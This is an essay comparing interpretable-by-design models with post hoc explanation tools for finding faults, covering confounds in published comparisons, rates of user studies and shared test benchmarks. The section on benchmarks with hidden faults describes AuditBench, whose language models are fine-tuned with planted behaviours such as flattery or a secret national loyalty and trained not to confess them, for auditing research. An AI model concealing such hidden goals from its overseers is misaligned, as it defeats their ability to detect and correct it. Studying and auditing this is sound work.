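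Better engineering could reduce this inefficiency but probably not remove it. Graphics chips do most of their arithmetic on dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit that design. On Nvidia's H100, according to Gao and colleagues, the circuits for dense blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. They conclude that sparse models can't match the efficiency of dense ones, and suggest using them to study dense models instead. One proposal is to train a sparse model with bridges on a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. That would require training only one sparse model for research, which is much easier to justify than running a sparse model for every user.

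### Labels, tuning and time

Concept labels take a lot of work to collect, and comparisons of accuracy leave that work out. The original CUB dataset has 11,788 photographs with 312 attributes each, or nearly 3.7 million judgements. At three seconds per judgement, labelling them would take about 3,000 hours. At the same speed, one person could label the backgrounds of all 4,795 Waterbirds training images in about four hours. Sagawa and colleagues needed only background labels like these to repair a dense network. But unlike concept labels, which can serve many purposes, background labels help only if someone already suspects that the background is a problem.

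A difference in labels doesn't always undermine a result. On chest X-rays, the bottleneck had more labels than the fine-tuned dense network but performed worse, so labels can't explain the dense network's lead.

Small additions to the labels can also matter. Marking the subject of each training sentence raised MEMIT's gain on capitals by 18.3 points. That is more than the difference between the Backpack's gain and GPT-J's gain from LoRA on any of the six tasks.

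The Backpack had another hidden advantage, a larger search for good settings. Hewitt and colleagues tried 25 settings for each method on the Backpack but only ten on GPT-J. If each random setting had a 10% chance of working well, ten tries would find a good one 65% of the time and 25 tries 93% of the time. The difference could matter a great deal under strict caps, where a slightly wrong learning rate can damage the model or leave it almost unchanged.

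Hewitt and colleagues also stored the Backpack's weights in a 32-bit format and GPT-J's in a 16-bit one that keeps only two or three significant digits. Rounding can erase very small changes to weights, and the strict caps require small changes. They don't test whether the lower precision hurt GPT-J's results, but MEMIT worked badly in this format, so they had to switch it to a different 16-bit one.

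Gao and colleagues were more even-handed in measuring circuit size, running 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task. Early results were usually poor and improved dramatically with tuning, so a study that pruned one model carefully and the other only a few times could find a large difference that came mostly from effort. However, Gao and colleagues spent researcher-days reading circuits by hand only for the sparse models.

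Comparisons of analysts' time should include preparation. An analyst may need an hour to read a concept list and a day to study a dense network, but somebody had to choose and label the concepts first. The dense network also takes preparation if the analyst needs sparse autoencoders. A developer who will inspect one model once should count all of this work, while one who will reuse the labels or autoencoders can divide it across those uses.

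### Does transparency cost accuracy?

Much of the capability problem would disappear if transparent models were as accurate as dense ones given the same resources. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued that transparency need not reduce accuracy, especially on structured data, such as tables whose columns have clear meanings. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) calls for using inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and that most people don't try to build an interpretable model.

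Kaur and colleagues' census models fit this argument, since the additive model was about as accurate as the boosted trees. This is only one dataset, but it shows that a readable model can match a strong black box on tabular data.

With images, the model first has to turn pixels into meaningful features, and accuracy can suffer. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) measured this drop in accuracy by training two classifiers on the output of the same frozen network. One predicted labels through a concept bottleneck and the other predicted them directly. On ImageNet100, a set of everyday images in 100 classes, the bottleneck scored 82.3% and the direct classifier 91.3%. On Places365, a set of scenes, they scored 33.6% and 47.3%.

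Training the bottleneck to imitate the direct classifier narrowed the gaps, raising the bottleneck's accuracy to 85.5% and 35.4%. With a stronger frozen network and a different model supplying the concept scores, the bottleneck reached 96.1% on ImageNet100, compared with 96.6% for the direct classifier. These results give Rudin's point about effort some support in vision, since part of the apparent loss of accuracy from transparency was due to choices that researchers could improve.

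But a bottleneck can also close the gap without using its concepts properly. Many recent bottlenecks calculate concept scores as weighted sums of the network's outputs, then class scores as weighted sums of the concept scores. Together, these two steps are equivalent to a single weighted sum. If a concept score is twice an activation and the class score is three times the concept score, the class score is six times the activation, whatever the concept is called.

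Tapli and colleagues replaced the concept names with random strings of letters, and a bottleneck of this type still scored above 85% on ImageNet100. When they added a nonlinear step before the concept scores, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points. They caution that bottlenecks trained to imitate a direct classifier still need testing for leakage. *Clarity* (2026) also reports that concept models can stay accurate even when their concepts are substantially wrong.

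Relying only on the named concepts may reduce accuracy on the CUB birds much more than the usual scores suggest. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the concept labels that annotators had given each photograph, and the best one identified 37.5% of the birds. A concept bottleneck model trained on the same kind of label identified 58.2%, so it must have used information that those labels don't contain. With the usual labels, which are identical for every bird of a species, the bottleneck model identified 72.6%.

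They then limited what each concept score could depend on. Using only the concept scores, a simple classifier could identify 72% of the birds when the scores were based on the whole photograph, but only 43% when they were based on small patches. Letting the species labels influence the patch-based scores during training raised the 43% to 55%, but lowered the share of correct concepts from 90.4% to 70.6%. Using this method to match a dense network's accuracy would therefore make the concept scores less trustworthy.

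The drop from 72% to 43% only roughly measures the accuracy lost by requiring faithful concepts, because small patches make some concepts harder to recognise and changing the network may have had other effects. The 37.5% ceiling is also uncertain, because only one person labelled each photograph and the labels contain mistakes. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agreed with the species-level ones only about 82% of the time. A better concept list with more careful labels might allow higher accuracy, but it would take more effort to produce.

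For language models, the drawback of building in interpretability depends on the design. Monet scored only about a point below a similar dense model, while the main drawback of sparse transformers is the extra compute they need. Recent like-for-like measurements for prototype networks are harder to find, so it is unclear how much accuracy they now lose.

### Controls that isolate the architecture

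Tapli and colleagues use one frozen network for both classifiers, a method other studies would do well to copy. Both classifiers receive the same information, so the network's general ability can't explain the difference between them. This method works for bottlenecks added to a finished network, but not for designs such as the Backpack or a sparse transformer, which must be trained from scratch.

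In those cases, researchers can deliberately weaken the dense model until it matches the transparent one, either by training a smaller version on the same text or by stopping training early. For the Backpack, Hewitt and colleagues' own 124-million-parameter transformer would be a suitable comparison. Adding random noise to a larger model's weights would also reduce its accuracy, but the resulting errors would have no meaningful cause for an analyst to find. Researchers should also check that the two models perform similarly on the behaviour they plan to edit, not only on average.

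Comparing a transparent model with dense models of several sizes would be safer than comparing it with a single matched model. If dense models with starting success rates of 40%, 55% and 70% gained 12, 9 and 6 points from editing, a transparent model that started at 55% and gained 15 points would have a six-point advantage that its starting level doesn't explain, while one that started at 40% and gained 12 would have no advantage. Hewitt and colleagues edited Pythia models of seven sizes, so researchers could plot gain against starting success rate for the Backpack's tasks without training any new language models.

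Researchers need separate controls for labels and effort. To control for labels, they can give the dense network the same concept labels as an extra training target, as Koh and colleagues did, and replace the bottleneck's concepts with random strings to see whether its advantage disappears. To control for effort, they can report results for every method after trying one, five, ten and 25 settings. If the Backpack already led on syntax after ten settings, its longer search couldn't explain the lead.

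## Why do the two research traditions rarely test against each other?

Few researchers compare the two kinds of model, and controls for capability, labels and effort matter only when someone does. There seems to be no published count of such comparisons, but two large reviews counted how often researchers test explanations on people at all.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews papers from twelve leading computer science conferences. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) draws on a search of Scopus, a large database of academic papers.

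| | Nauta and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers counted | 312 that introduced an explanation method, 2014–2020 | 18,254 on explainable AI, over about a decade |
| How they looked for tests on people | Read the main text of each paper | Searched titles and abstracts, then reviewed the 253 matches |
| Share with such a test | 22% | 0.7% (128 papers) |

The first figure is about thirty times the second, and much of the gap probably comes from how Suh and colleagues searched for papers. A paper counted in their 0.7% only if its title or abstract mentioned something like a "user evaluation". HIVE, which had 950 participants, would probably not have appeared in their results, because its title and abstract don't contain "XAI" or place a word like "interpretable" right beside "AI". Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7%.

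Even the higher figure amounts to only about 69 papers, about 16 of which tested experts in the relevant field. A third of the 312 papers offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing-looking examples. The anecdotal share fell over the years, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

Neither review counted head-to-head comparisons. Nauta and colleagues also left out work that uses explanations to investigate a model, for example to check whether it is right for the wrong reasons, so their figures exclude some of the research closest to debugging. A comparison without human participants, such as the one by Laguna and colleagues, would not count as a user study in either review.

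In 2022, Kim and colleagues believed that their study, HIVE, was the first to compare methods with different forms of explanation. Kaur and colleagues had already compared additive models with SHAP on tabular data, so the claim is safer if limited to images. Kim and colleagues also believed they were the first to test BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with people, although the first two date from 2019.

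### Different aims and different scores

Rudin argued in a 2018 paper that transparent models should replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions. Most researchers who develop post hoc tools want to understand models that people already use or plan to use. Each side has an argument that makes comparing the two approaches seem unnecessary.

*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) makes the usual argument for replacing black boxes, which is that post hoc methods only approximate them and can misrepresent their reasoning, so people making high-stakes decisions should prefer models that are interpretable from the start. Madsen and colleagues similarly object that post hoc tools try to explain language models that developers never trained to be explained. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that post hoc methods are appealing because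 they work with any model, so developers don't have to give up accuracy. It lists interpretable models as a separate line of research and then concentrates on post hoc explanations.

None of these arguments settles which approach helps people find more faults. An exact explanation can be too long or confusing to help, while an approximate one can still show that a model relies on the image background.

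The two traditions also use different scores. For a post hoc method, researchers often measure fidelity, which is how closely the explanation's output matches the model's. Nauta and colleagues explain that fidelity doesn't apply to a transparent model, because the explanation and the model are the same thing, so they accept predictive accuracy instead. A paper on a transparent model could therefore count as having a quantitative evaluation without any test of whether people understand the model.

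When researchers do compare both kinds of method on one measure, the choice of measure can determine which does better. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) treated a glass-box model's exact ranking of its features as the correct answer and measured how well post hoc methods recovered it, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. A version of SHAP that works with any model scored 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it, never scored much above 0.63. The overlap between its top ten features and the true top ten was equivalent to about six shared features.

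This is useful evidence that post hoc rankings, particularly LIME's, can be wrong. But the glass-box model would score 1 by definition, so it could not have lost. The test also doesn't show whether an analyst with the exact ranking would notice more errors.

Lee and colleagues judge both traditions by the same standards, asking whether a method's claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new failures. They rate concept bottlenecks as falsifiable, possibly reproducible and not predictive. They rate sparse autoencoders as possibly falsifiable, not reproducible and possibly predictive. They base these ratings on argument and a reading of earlier work, not on an experiment that tests both methods on the same fault.

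### Practical obstacles

A researcher who wants to run a comparison may not have a task that suits both kinds of method. Developers originally built GradCAM and BagNet for ImageNet's everyday objects, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree had models for bird species. To compare all four on birds, Kim and colleagues had to train an ordinary network and a new BagNet. They did not test the prototype networks on ImageNet, so all four can be compared only on birds.

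Many tools also work with only one architecture. Sense finetuning needs sense vectors, which an ordinary transformer doesn't have. The same problem can arise between two interpretable-by-design models. Enouen and Galhotra, for example, could not use ProtoPDebug on their post hoc bottleneck.

Explanations in different forms are also hard to compare. Researchers often test a heatmap by deleting the highlighted pixels or checking whether they overlap with the object, but Kim and colleagues note that these measures don't apply to prototypes. They gave participants the same task for every method but had to design a separate interface for each. They acknowledge that some explanations are harder to absorb than others, and that this difficulty is part of what a study should measure. Simplifying a difficult explanation removes some of that difficulty, but participants may not be able to do the task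 if it isn't simplified.

User studies are less expensive than their reputation suggests. One of the GradCAM studies cost $70 for 50 participants, paid at $12 an hour. At that rate, 50 ProtoPNet sessions of average length (13.6 minutes) would cost about $136. Kim and colleagues say the real obstacles are the time, effort and expertise needed to design a study and build its interface.

Studies of debugging need even more preparation. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, studied how machine-learning practitioners look for bugs in image classifiers. They first interviewed 18 practitioners, refined their designs with practitioners' feedback and built a working interface with several kinds of explanation. They then ran 18 sessions, in which two-thirds of the participants identified bugs. The example in their design was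 a bird classifier that recognised gila woodpeckers by the cactus they were sitting on. To add a transparent model, the researchers would have needed a second interface of similar quality, and 18 participants would have been too few to detect anything but a very large difference between the two.

For language models, building the transparent model can be the larger expense. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion. It also had to build a system for labelling text with concepts, which produced a library of more than 33,000 concepts and annotated over a trillion tokens. A university group studying debugging could not easily repeat this.

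But researchers can sometimes use models that others have already trained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied a sparse transformer trained by Gao and colleagues. Madsen and colleagues trained smaller language models with and without the concept module, using the same two basic designs, to measure how much the module reduced capability. Those pairs would suit a debugging comparison well, because the models in each pair differ mainly in whether they have the module, which is meant to make them readable.

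### What a new method has to beat

Researchers who propose a method usually have to show that it improves on a baseline. According to Kim and colleagues, papers on interpretable-by-design image models typically showed that accuracy was competitive with an ordinary network, then used a few examples to show that the model was interpretable. Nobody gave the ordinary network a post hoc tool and compared how well people could debug the two models.

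More recent papers often stay within one family. Enouen and Galhotra tested only transparent models, as did Lai and colleagues, while Cao and colleagues worked mainly with dense ones. Laguna and colleagues and Marks and colleagues are exceptions. These papers aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how common such exceptions are.

Publication incentives probably favour comparisons within a family. A new prototype method can reuse the dataset, code and score of the previous one, and reviewers can easily recognise a small improvement. A comparison across families takes more work and may produce a mixed result that depends on the task. However, convenience alone could explain the same choices, even if reviewers would have welcomed a broader test.

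Some researchers think the incentives need to change. Suh and colleagues ask reviewers to push back on papers that claim explainability with little or no evidence. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls on the field to reward work that people can act on and to evaluate it in realistic settings. These appeals don't measure what reviewers currently reward.

The belief that transparent models don't need testing may matter as much as incentives. Both reviews found papers that skipped evaluation because the model was supposedly interpretable by design. Nauta and colleagues cite the objections that a transparent model can grow too large for anyone to follow and that its explanations should meet the same standards as post hoc ones.

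### Benchmarks with hidden faults

The cost of human participants is a weaker reason not to compare the two traditions now that AI agents can do the investigating. In an auditing game, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a language model and measure whether a tool helps an investigator find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours (such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country), two ways of planting the behaviour, and two ways of training the model not to confess it.

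Their investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target and use one additional tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each target and each of 13 tool configurations, which came to more than 11,000 runs. A study of that size would be impractical with human analysts.

All 56 target models in AuditBench are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model from Meta, and a second set uses Qwen 3 14B, which is also dense. AuditBench therefore compares tools for dense models and includes no transparent architecture. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to hide a quirk as the most common form of auditing game. Other games built this way probably leave out transparent architectures too, because most of the capable models available for fine-tuning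 are dense.

Adding a transparent model would be difficult. The target has to hold a conversation well enough to flatter someone or conceal a loyalty, which rules out Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers because they were trained only on Python code. Steerling-8B is more plausible, but its predictions don't depend entirely on named concepts, so fine-tuning might plant the behaviour in a part of the model that nobody can read. The result would then depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour as well as on the architecture.

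AuditBench's results also suggest that a transparent model should be compared with a dense model audited using well-designed prompts. With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%, while sparse autoencoders helped little. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. A transparent model could outperform a dense one audited with sparse autoencoders but still do worse than a dense one audited with better prompts.

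### Does anyone need the comparison?

The best argument against these comparisons is that many people can't choose between the two kinds of model. A company already using a dense model can't quickly turn it into a concept bottleneck model. Its engineers need to know which post hoc tool works best on the model they have, and AuditBench is the right kind of test for that.

Other users need a transparent model regardless of which approach is better for debugging. Suppose a regulator requires an insurer to state exactly how a driver's age affects the premium. An additive model provides the curve it uses to calculate that effect, while SHAP values for a dense model only estimate it. The dense model would not meet the requirement even if analysts found more bugs with SHAP.

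Both points are sound, but they apply when circumstances have already settled the choice. The company will eventually train or buy another model, and will then have to decide whether readable parts are worth paying for. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times more compute. This result helps a buyer judge the model's capability, but it doesn't show how many more faults her engineers would find or fix. The insurer also has to choose among transparent designs and decide whether to check them with post hoc tools, since a readable model can still have hidden faults.

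### Proposals for shared tests

In 2021, Idahl and colleagues proposed a public collection of models with verified bugs, so that researchers could test their tools on the same faults. They would plant each bug by adding a misleading pattern, or decoy, to the training data. They describe a decoy partly by its coverage, the share of examples that contain it, and its productivity, the largest share of those examples with the same label. In the Waterbirds dataset, land backgrounds have a coverage of 74% and a productivity of 98%, because they appear in 74% of the images and 98% of the birds in those images are landbirds.

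The proposal covers only post hoc explanations of text classifiers, but its method would suit a comparison between the model families. Developers can train a transparent model and a dense one on the same decoy data, whereas AuditBench's method starts from a finished model. They would still have to check that both models learned the decoy. For example, Idahl and colleagues point out that a model that ignores word order can't learn a pattern based on it. Analysts would find no such bug in that model, however good its explanations were.

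Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, suggest testing explanations on simulated users first. They give a machine-learning model the same information a person would see, such as a data point and its explanation, train it on examples with known answers, and measure its accuracy on new ones. If the model can't learn to answer correctly, the explanation may not contain the information people would need.

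Chen and colleagues used simulated users to test additive models as well as SHAP and LIME, so their tests cover both traditions. In one task, the simulated users judged whether a model's training data contained an error, with faults taken from Kaur and colleagues' study. Large differences in how well the explanations worked for the simulated users matched large differences for people.

Simulated users are meant to help researchers choose what to include in a user study, not to replace one. One of Kaur and colleagues' participants saw the spike at age 38 and accepted it, while a simulated user trained on labelled examples could learn that such a spike indicates a fault. The simulation therefore tests whether evidence of the fault is present, but not whether a person who sees it will become suspicious.

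It is unclear how widely other groups have used either proposal. Laguna et al. and Marks et al. both later designed their own tests. HIVE has had clearer success, since its developers released the code and at least two other studies have built on it. One, co-written by a member of the HIVE team, examined example-based explanations and how complex concept-based explanations should be. Another, by Borycki et al., tested EPIC.

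Researchers have also begun to reuse AuditBench's models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them before testing its own method for exposing hidden behaviour. Only seven passed, which required showing the planted behaviour in more than half of responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Teams that use a shared collection therefore still need to check each fault, and a team that added transparent models would have to run the same check on them.
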